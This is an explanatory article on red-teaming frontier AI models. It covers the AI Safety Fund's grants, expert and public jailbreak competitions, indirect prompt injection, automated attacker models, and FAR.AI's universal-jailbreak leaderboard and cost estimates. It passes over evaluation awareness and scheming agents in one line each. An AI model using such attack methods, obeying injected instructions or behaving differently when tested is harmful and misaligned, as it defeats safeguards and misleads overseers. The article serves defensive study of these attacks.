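# Red-teaming techniques for frontier AI models and the AI Safety Fund

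## What is red-teaming, and what has the AI Safety Fund paid for?

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses. A tester might try to coax a chatbot into giving advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, or leave a hostile instruction in a document that an AI assistant will read. When the attempt works, the developer learns of a fault that it can repair, or at least consider before releasing the model. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks its own side's systems to learn what a real adversary could do. Much of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a fault in one of them can give expert help to people who would misuse it.

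By 2023 AI developers were using "red-teaming" for several different activities. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded that year, tried to define the term. The Forum's *What is red teaming?* describes "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". Including infrastructure widens the target from the model's answers to the data, servers and applications around it. The FMF also treats red-teaming as a loop in which testers find faults, the developer measures how common they are and adds mitigations, and then testing starts again. Its examples, one from each founder, range from panels of experts to one language model attacking another.

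Taken literally, that definition covers almost any safety test, so it helps to distinguish red-teaming from related practices. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers in the same way. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and need not involve anyone trying to get round the model's defences. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the faults they report, however they found them. In red-teaming, the tester adapts when an approach fails, thinking about why it failed and trying another.

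That freedom to adapt matters in practice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran 1,445 prompts through ten publicly available guardrail models, which are filters that sort harmful requests from harmless ones. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. Its overall score of 85.3% implies that only about a tenth of the prompts were new, so the lower figure rests on perhaps 150 cases, but a drop of 57 points is too large to be noise. Testing on the public prompts alone would not have revealed it. The filter may have been trained on the public prompts or similar ones, or the new attacks may have been harder. Another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points.

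A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as a filter that blocks questions about making nerve agents. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Indirect prompt injection targets AI agents, which are models that take actions such as sending mail or running code. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successes, so 30 successes in 200 attempts make an ASR of 15%.

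### The fund and its first round

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced the AI Safety Fund (AISF) in October 2023, in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, which put the fund's size at more than $10 million. The money came from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Earlier that year, the companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to make it easier for third parties to discover and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The FMF presented the fund as an important part of keeping that pledge.

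It gave the fund's primary focus as "new model evaluations and techniques for red teaming AI models", to help test for potentially dangerous capabilities. This wording matters for judging what came later, because it lists evaluations and red-teaming together as ways to help measure what models can do. If the fund had spent everything on benchmarks, it would have neglected red-teaming without quite contradicting its stated focus.

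The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administered the grants, with an advisory committee drawn from independent experts, AI companies and experienced grantmakers. The first round began in April 2024, with researchers invited to take part instead of entering an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the grantees would work on new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models, "including evaluations, red-teaming, and benchmarking", and the fund would publish their names in July. By August the Forum had described the initial round as complete and was planning another call for the fall.

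In its first round, the fund would pay only for research on "deployed versions" of models. Grantees could not use the money to test a model before its release, when a bad finding can still delay the launch, or to study an internal version without safeguards. The second exclusion fits poorly with the fund's purpose, because when a deployed model gives no useful help with a dangerous task, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. Developers have given their own invited testers more access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI let outside experts try early versions of GPT-4, and Anthropic gave biosecurity specialists an interface without the monitoring that covers its public products. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly get around the condition, because a researcher can remove the safeguards from a deployed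 copy.

### The calls of late 2024

The second round was open to all applicants. On 18 November 2024 Meridian issued the AI Safety Fund's *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) and *Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024), which offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for up to a year and aimed to fund eight to ten projects across the two fields. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) followed on 16 December, with a ceiling of $500,000, and also covered ways to authenticate AI-generated media. Not all the calls kept the rule about deployed models. The cybersecurity and agent calls asked for projects on frontier models "and their deployed versions", which an applicant could read strictly or loosely. The biosecurity call had no such phrase and also accepted projects on related software, such as tools for designing biological molecules.

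Red-teaming was a small part of these documents. The biosecurity call listed it, alongside benchmarks and uplift studies, under one of six topics, on whether models could hide the making of a biological weapon from normal oversight. (An uplift study compares how well people do a task alone and with an AI system's help.) The cybersecurity call was for benchmarks, uplift studies, forecasts and tests of social engineering. The agent call was mostly about identity, oversight and unexpected behaviour. Neither used the word red-teaming, although some topics required adversarial work. For instance, researchers who proposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model had to show that their method would withstand hostile prompts and retraining, and those working on watermarks had to test them against deliberate removal.

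In each call, Meridian also assured applicants that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of those funders would not disqualify a proposal. That assurance became somewhat weaker in June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was winding down. The FMF has managed the fund directly since then. The change does not necessarily affect any grant, but it ends the arm's-length arrangement of 2023, because a body founded by four of the leading developers now pays people to find flaws in leading developers' models.

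### Who received the money

In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. More than 100 teams had submitted proposals, so about one in ten succeeded, and the average grant was a little over $450,000. The table groups the projects by the work their titles describe.

| Grantee | Subject of the project | Kind of work |
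|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks | Red-teaming |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in large language models | Close to red-teaming |
| FutureHouse | AI-driven design of experiments | Benchmark |
| SecureBio | Agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Capability evaluation |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Capability evaluation |
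| Nemesys Insights | ICS, presumably industrial control systems | Benchmark and human study |
| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work with and without AI tools | Human study |
| Apollo Research | Detecting scheming, or covert pursuit of unintended goals, by agents | Monitoring tool |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting protein-based biological threats | Detection tool |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Oversight tool |
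| University of Toronto | Sanctions among groups of AI agents | Study of agent behaviour |

Red-teaming accounts for one of the eleven projects, or two on a generous reading. Five are benchmarks, capability evaluations or human studies, and three are monitoring or detection tools. Titles are only a crude guide to what a project involves. Anyone who measures a dangerous capability in a model with safeguards has to get past its refusals, so SecureBio or the Illinois group may well do some red-teaming. But very few of these grants have the stated aim of developing new attack or testing techniques, which the 2023 announcement promised.

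The first round is harder to count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, from June 2025, includes two funded projects, both benchmarks. Both were finished earlier in 2025, within months of the January deadline for second-round proposals and well before that round's winners were announced, so they almost certainly belong to the first round. Two projects are too few to estimate what share of that round went to red-teaming, which the fund had expressly invited. Together with the second cohort, they make 13 identifiable projects, only one of which has red-teaming in its title. The fund has mostly paid for the evaluation half of its stated focus, which roughly matches the calls for proposals of late 2024. Benchmarks also have an obvious attraction for a funder because other people can run them again on the next model, whereas a particular attack may stop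 working once the developer has patched it.

### What the grants have produced

The clearest red-teaming product is ARES, the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* says the fund paid for it and names SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, as its partner. Faculty argues that human testers bring depth and realism and adapt as a conversation develops, but their work is slow to scale. Automated question sets scale easily, but many allow only a single exchange or use stilted prompts unlike a real attacker's, so they can underestimate what a persistent person would extract over several turns. Faculty designed ARES to extend the experts' reach rather than replace them, and built it for biological threats first.

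FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, is a more difficult case. Its funded project is titled "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models", which suggests that it measures how far attackers can get beyond what safeguards are supposed to allow. The group has published work on that theme. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its survey of its own projects, describes a Safety Gap Toolkit, which addresses the removal of safeguards from open-weight models, and "jailbreak-tuning", which combines a jailbreak with further training of the model on harmful data. Jailbreak-tuning brought DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 close to 100% on a scale of harmfulness. FAR.AI has since added a public leaderboard of developers' misuse safeguards, which prompted The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

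The AISF probably did not pay for all of this work, and the similarity between two titles is weak evidence of which donor paid for what. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An AISF grant at the $600,000 ceiling would be about 2% of that total.

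The evidence that the fund supported the two early benchmarks is firmer, because the FMF itself says so. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many with original photographs and micrographs, on practical troubleshooting of virus experiments. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports the result that drew notice in 2025: expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in direct comparison. These scores show that a model had overtaken most experts on this test by then, but they are no guide to current systems, because o3 is now several generations old. The VCT also measures only a model's knowledge, not whether its safeguards would keep that knowledge from someone trying to extract it, which is what red-teamers test.

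Nemesys Insights built the other, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework (BBG), with about 1,000 prompts organized by the steps an attacker would have to complete. The developers withheld the dataset pending a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous. A first paper, by Ackerman and colleagues, came out in 2025 and is cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) calls the framework an important step towards realistic threat scenarios but objects that it looks at tasks one by one and has no explicit scale for how a misuse attempt escalates. The researchers who raise this objection have their own approach to promote, but the objection fairly describes what a set of separate prompts leaves out.

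In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium that FAR.AI leads and that includes Nemesys Insights. The three-year contract will draw on established tests, including the VCT, one of the fund's benchmarks. All three organisations are grantees of the fund, and they are now helping to put the EU's AI Act into practice. A large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices with biological procedures, which the FMF announced in June 2025, is sometimes mentioned alongside this work, but the FMF and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are paying for it themselves rather than through the fund.

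The FMF has said that the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security, but it has not specified the bottlenecks or how much money is left. Subtracting the second cohort's grants from the original sum leaves around $5 million, which also has to cover the first-round grants and running costs. As of August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page listed no grants after those of December 2025.

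## What do human experts and open competitions each find?

The AI Safety Fund has mostly paid for repeatable tests, many of which grew out of specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Other attacks come from open competitions, where thousands of people try to break anonymous models for prize money.

### An expert exercise, step by step

Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The Frontier Model Forum published the exercise as a case study. Anthropic and the experts first chose the threats that better AI could make worse. They then identified the barriers that stop people from carrying out those threats, and set diagnostic tasks to test whether a model could get someone past them. For example, if the threat is a person with some laboratory training who wants to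 grow a pathogen, one barrier is that experiments fail for reasons no textbook covers. A sensible diagnostic task is then to work out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test later turned this kind of task into test questions.

Next, the experts probed the model at length. Anthropic had taught them to jailbreak it, so they could continue after a refusal. A model adds substantially to the risk only if it is precise and reliable across many tasks, so one alarming answer was not enough to show danger. If a project has ten necessary steps and the model gives correct advice on each 80% of the time, a user who cannot spot its errors will get all ten right only about 11% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Measuring that reliability requires someone who already knows the right answers.

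Anthropic then turned the findings into quantitative tests that it could run on later models. The experts had found that the model sometimes gave expert-level information, though rarely in most areas, with signs that larger models did better. Anthropic worried that within two or three years, models without mitigations could help people misuse biology more than search engines do. That period has now passed, and the virology scores of 2025 support the part of the forecast about knowledge, but they don't show whether anyone has used such knowledge to do harm. Threat modelling with specialists has become ordinary practice, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) treats it as the basis for assessing dangerous capabilities in general.

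OpenAI's exercise on GPT-4 was broader and shallower. The company began recruiting in August 2022 and brought in 41 outside experts in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. It first guessed where the risks were highest, then adjusted as results came in. Microsoft tested the same model with its own staff. More than 20 specialists explored the raw model, and more than 50 later attacked Bing Chat, the product built on it, in weekly rounds. The second group worked from a list of known risks and still found new ones, so testing the model alone would have missed some of the product's faults.

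*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the choices behind such a campaign. One difficult choice is which version of the model to give testers. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by release, while a later version shows whether the safeguards hold. Testers record their prompts and the model's replies, rate the risk and explain the rating. OpenAI then decides whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and turns the best examples into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts modelled on the testers' own, and used a classifier to check whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote the forbidden ones.

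The same loop was still in use in September 2026. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes jailbreak testing by insiders and outsiders, new rounds of automated attacks, and regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work. These tests stop known faults from returning but cannot find new ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk, so an outside tester whose account is flagged may get more refusals than other users do.

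Experts become more important once a model gets the top score on a fixed test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also ran expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and operating system. These tests used a special access level, so they measure what the model can do more than what an ordinary customer could get from it. The system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, also warns about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can mislead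 human experts as well as automated tests.

### How a competition works

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public competitions since September 2024. In the first, 631 people made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan. Contestants chat with an agent that has a code name, such as Polaris or Vega, and try to make it carry out a specified behaviour. In one case, they had to get a shopping assistant to buy overpriced earbuds without the user's consent. The code names make it harder for contestants to exploit what they already know about a company's model, and the rules of one contest forbade trying to identify the models. Contestants also had to keep their solutions private until 30 days after the contest ended.

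An automated grader checks each submission against written criteria and immediately accepts or rejects it. Contestants can appeal to human reviewers. In a contest linked to the DEF CON hacker convention, Gray Swan also required the model to produce most of the harmful content, so contestants couldn't paste something dangerous into the prompt and have the model repeat it.

The best-documented contest is the agent challenge that the UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful breaks across 22 models and 44 target behaviours, released in four waves. The institute helped calibrate the grader and reviewed every appeal by hand. In total, 161 contestants shared $171,800. The contest also offered prizes for finding over-refusals, where a model turned down a harmless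 request, since a model that refused everything would otherwise have looked perfect.

Success rates ranged from 1.47% of chats for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, both long since superseded. These rates don't show how well the best attackers did. The top five contestants each finished with 924 unique breaks and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 44 times 21, they had probably run out of combinations of behaviour and model that still earned points. Contestants broke every model on every behaviour. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports both a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats, apparently for the same contest. The two figures are compatible because the first is the share of agents that somebody managed to break, while the second is measured per chat.

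The ranking also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI's o3 entered late and faced only 13,958 chats, against 118,905 for the standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is enough for a stable percentage, but by then the contestants had had weeks to refine their attacks, so comparisons with o3's 2.50% may make models that faced less practised contestants look better than they should. Seven of the 22 models were still anonymous when the results came out, at their developers' request. The sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks, so they learned much more than the public did.

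### Why attacks travel from strong models to weak ones

A later competition tested only indirect prompt injection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) analyzed the results with Gray Swan, several developers and its British counterpart in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, which acted as coding assistants, operated computers or used other tools. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer.

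After the contest, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models and in other scenarios. Attacks that had beaten a robust model were particularly likely to beat weaker ones, but those that had beaten a weak model transferred less reliably to robust ones. This may be partly because some attacks are stronger than others and some models more resistant. But models must also have weaknesses of their own, because otherwise every attack that beat a robust model would work on all the weaker ones, and Zou puts the share of attacks that transfer to other models at between 15% and 50%. CAISI suggests that the attacks that transfer best exploit a weakness that many models share in how they follow instructions.

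Attacks gathered from easily broken models are therefore a poor test of a well-defended one, which may pass only because the attacks are weak. Attacks that have beaten the best-defended model are far more useful to a smaller developer checking its own product and to a criminal choosing a target.

### What a low success rate means over many attempts

Gray Swan now publishes results continuously in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By early December 2026, its challenge series had reached 19 challenges, 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, with more than $1 million in prizes. The newest challenge, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November and ranked 24 models. The hardest to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. The tracker also lists 4,508 red-teamers, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks (2.8% of attempts) across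 26 models. These totals cover too few models to describe the whole series and most likely belong to Hazard Hunt, although its ranking has two fewer models. They can't be compared with the 2025 results to measure progress, because an attempt is now a single message, whereas in 2025 it was a whole chat.

Even with percentages this small, an attacker who can try many times may well succeed. On Gray Swan's benchmark for chemical misuse, which is separate from the competition, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance for a single attempt. Over 50 attempts, 1.4% becomes about 51%. The model's 2.9% on biological misuse becomes 77%, and the 5.7% that Gemini 4 Neon scored on chemical misuse becomes 95%. At 0.3% per attempt, an attacker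 would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success could be higher or lower than 51%. Suppose that 1.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do. Someone who sends one randomly chosen attack 50 times then has a 1.4% chance of success, while someone who tries 50 different attacks, picked at random, has a roughly 51% chance. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But a developer that monitors its users may close the account long before the fiftieth try. The 51% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small chances add up, but it is a poor forecast of any particular attacker's success.

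Gray Swan's totals show how wrong the assumption can be. The 4,508 red-teamers averaged about 1,260 messages each. At a uniform 2.8% success rate per message, practically anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but skill must account for some of the gap.

A smaller contest shows differences in skill more clearly. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day event with 11 tasks that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran together. About 98% of active players solved the first task and 34% the last. The first figure is high partly because "active" meant having solved at least one task, which only 217 of the 504 people who registered had done. The average for the last task hides a wide gap between players.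 Of the 124 who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the last one, compared with just one of the other 93.

### Who can judge harm, and who decides what it is

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. This is the best argument for open contests, since no developer recruiting experts in chemistry or security would have thought to invite him. The main weakness of open contests is that someone skilled at persuading models may not know whether the resulting recipe would work, and people outside the field can't tell a fluent but useless answer from a dangerous one.

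Competitions avoid this problem by scoring broken rules instead of danger. In the 2025 challenge, contestants could score by making an agent leak passwords or, according to Gray Swan, by getting an AI legal assistant to discuss cereal as soup. Both were policy violations. The 62,000 breaks are therefore good evidence that agents can be persuaded to break their instructions, but weak evidence of how much damage would follow.

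Experts can judge the damage, but they are few, and Ahmad and colleagues expect the shortage to get worse. The more advanced a model's answers are, the more its tester has to know to tell whether they are dangerous. Attacking agents in open competitions also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do it has shrunk. The company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, more than seven times the prize money of its first contest. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers. Vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. These private contests combine some of the variety of an open competition with the access that experts get, but outsiders hear little about the results.

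Critics of both methods object that whoever organises the exercise decides what counts as harm. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They argue that the public can test systems companies have already built but has no say while those systems are being developed. They think red-teaming should also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, as military and security red teams do for whatever they test.

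The objection applies most clearly to contests with fixed targets. A participant in the 2025 challenge who discovered a harm outside its 44 kinds would have earned nothing for it. More open formats can do better. A public challenge at DEF CON prioritised major flaws in a language model over one-off jailbreaks, according to a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. During OpenAI's open-ended testing of GPT-4o, red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, and the company built new tests and safeguards in response. Singh and colleagues themselves credit public events with teaching people how these systems fail, which should help those people say what they want tested. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva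 Kumar, 2026) presents as a way to identify emerging risks. The alliance brings in people who may recognise harms that a company's own staff would miss, though Microsoft still decides what to do about those harms.

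## How is red-teaming automated, and does it match human attackers?

Skilled human attackers are scarce and every new model needs fresh testing, so automated red-teaming uses another model as the attacker. The attacker model writes a test, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answer for harm. The score then guides the next attempt. For example, to find out what makes a customer-service bot insult people, the attacker might send it a thousand complaints. If the judge flagged twelve replies as rude, the complaints that prompted them would become the starting point for the next thousand. The judge matters as much as the attacker, because if it counts sarcasm as an insult, the attacker will learn to provoke sarcasm.

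### From Gopher to trained attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested automated red-teaming at DeepMind on a chatbot built from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They also used Gopher as the attacker, giving it the start of a list of questions to ask someone and letting it continue until it had written half a million different ones. A smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive remarks in conversation, judged the replies. About 3.7% of the questions, 18,444 in all, drew an offensive reply. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on red-teaming wrongly gives this number as approximately 500,000, which is how many questions Gopher wrote.

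The researchers generated the half-million questions without feedback, then added feedback in several ways. The most powerful was reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker model for each offensive reply it elicits and adjusts its behaviour to elicit more. In its most aggressive form, this attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. The high success rate therefore came mostly from finding one fault repeatedly, not from finding many different faults.

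A stronger penalty for straying from ordinary questions fixed much of this. The attacker's questions were then as difficult and varied as a set written by paid human adversaries. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models were finding different faults and that developers should use both.

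For years, automated attackers struggled to produce attacks that were both varied and effective. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how they either repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work. Better attacker models have helped. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes using reinforcement learning to turn frontier models into attackers, so that the attacker would improve whenever the underlying models did. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a successor, GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained against defender models. The attacker is rewarded for successful exploits, and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks, so the attacker has to find stronger attacks as the defences improve. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an AI agent revises the whole attack strategy after each round instead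 of only rewording the prompts.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, one of the AI Safety Fund's grantees, launched a public leaderboard in July 2026 that uses static attacks, which nobody changes in response to feedback from the target model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' safeguards, so it helps to send every model the same attacks. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and a program combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. One experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand from the same blocks.

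The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little plausible innocent use, and half openly stated a harmful aim. Running every candidate jailbreak on every request against four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI filtered the candidates in stages. It first tested each one on eight requests in a domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tested these on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, it ran the remaining candidates on all 72 requests and counted only those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

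| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | From 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each count covers jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many tries. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a twelvefold difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was about 26-fold. The expert had not tailored the candidates to any particular model.

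In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model had written anything. In the other domains, Google's system blocked fewer than 3% of requests at that stage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken in every one of those domains. This looks like good evidence for putting separate filters around a model. Other defences can work too, since very few chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol were blocked this way and it still yielded no universal jailbreak in that domain. Newer versions of a model may improve in only some domains. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

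Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must withstand known and easily discoverable jailbreaks of these types, so that none reliably yields usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers already run the necessary defences, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have prevented. The standard doesn't cover harder attacks, so passing it doesn't show that a model would withstand them.

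### What a jailbreak costs

The average costs in the table are total spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so FAR.AI would have spent about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 (63 × $58) and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 × $278). The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that extracted harmful information in every domain. The technical report doesn't support that, because no candidate was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

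An average is also a poor guide to what one attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten small variations on one idea are not ten independent chances of finding it. An appendix to the report models an attacker who tries candidates one by one, testing each on eight requests and the promising ones on about 100 more to confirm that they are reliable. The estimated cost is the cost per attempt, times the attempts per candidate, times the number of candidates tried before one succeeds, adjusted for near-duplicates. Outside biology, the estimates are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rank in the same order as in the announcement, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain in the announcement, at $24, but in the appendix it is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken.

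When a search finds no jailbreaks, the cost per jailbreak can't be calculated directly, but the failures still help estimate how rare jailbreaks are. If a share *p* of all possible candidates worked, the chance of 1,000 random ones all failing would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 candidates work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 or so on average to find one that does. The report's lower bound of about $14,200 implies that each candidate costs roughly $43 to try.

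Timm and colleagues describe this $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend. Strictly, it is a lower bound on the average cost, since a lucky attacker could succeed with the first candidate. It also looks too high for an attacker who screens candidates first. The report gives the same figure with or without screening, although screening made Grok and Gemini five to eleven times cheaper to break. Without screening, breaking Grok 4.5 would cost $719 to $954, so the demonstrated gap on equal terms is at least 15-fold, not the "over a hundredfold" in the announcement. The real gap could be far larger, because nobody knows whether a universal jailbreak of this kind exists for the two stronger models.

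Above all, the bound applies only to someone who draws candidates at random from FAR.AI's building blocks. It doesn't cover someone who knows a technique outside the 67, or who studies the model's refusals and adjusts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the institute's testers had broken every frontier system they tried. Biological misuse took them about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Stronger safeguards had slowed the testers, which is valuable, but had not made any of those models unbreakable.

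### When the judge is wrong

FAR.AI's counts also depend on its automatic judge. To check it, five of the group's red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand, and reviewers re-examined any disagreements with the judge without seeing the earlier verdicts. The judge undercounted successful jailbreaks. It missed 58 of 246 and wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 other responses. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it missed 21 of 85, about a quarter.

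When the judge misses successes, safeguards look stronger, and jailbreaks more expensive, than they are. The 75% pass mark makes the effect worse. If the judge missed a quarter of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 68% and not be counted. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since 231 of the expert's candidates passed against Gemini, which would be very unlikely if they were. Still, the true totals are probably higher than the published ones. The order of Grok and Gemini seems reliable, since the judge missed a similar share of successes (23%) for Grok 4.3, the version that FAR.AI checked.

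Less is known about the judge's accuracy on the stronger models. The sample included 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both predecessors of the models on the leaderboard, and none was a successful jailbreak. FAR.AI could therefore show that the judge rarely mistook a failed jailbreak for a successful one on these models, but could not measure how often it would miss a real success.

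Other judges overcount successes. Gautam and colleagues first gave a panel of three judge models a widely used set of scoring instructions. Only 66.5% of the successes the panel flagged were genuine, because the instructions led it to confuse discussing a dangerous topic with giving real help. New instructions raised the figure to 91.3%, but the share of real successes the panel missed rose from 9% to 14%. The same models can therefore overcount or undercount depending on their instructions. Overcounting is especially harmful when the score guides the attacker, which may then learn to fool the judge instead of the target. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

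### People against programs

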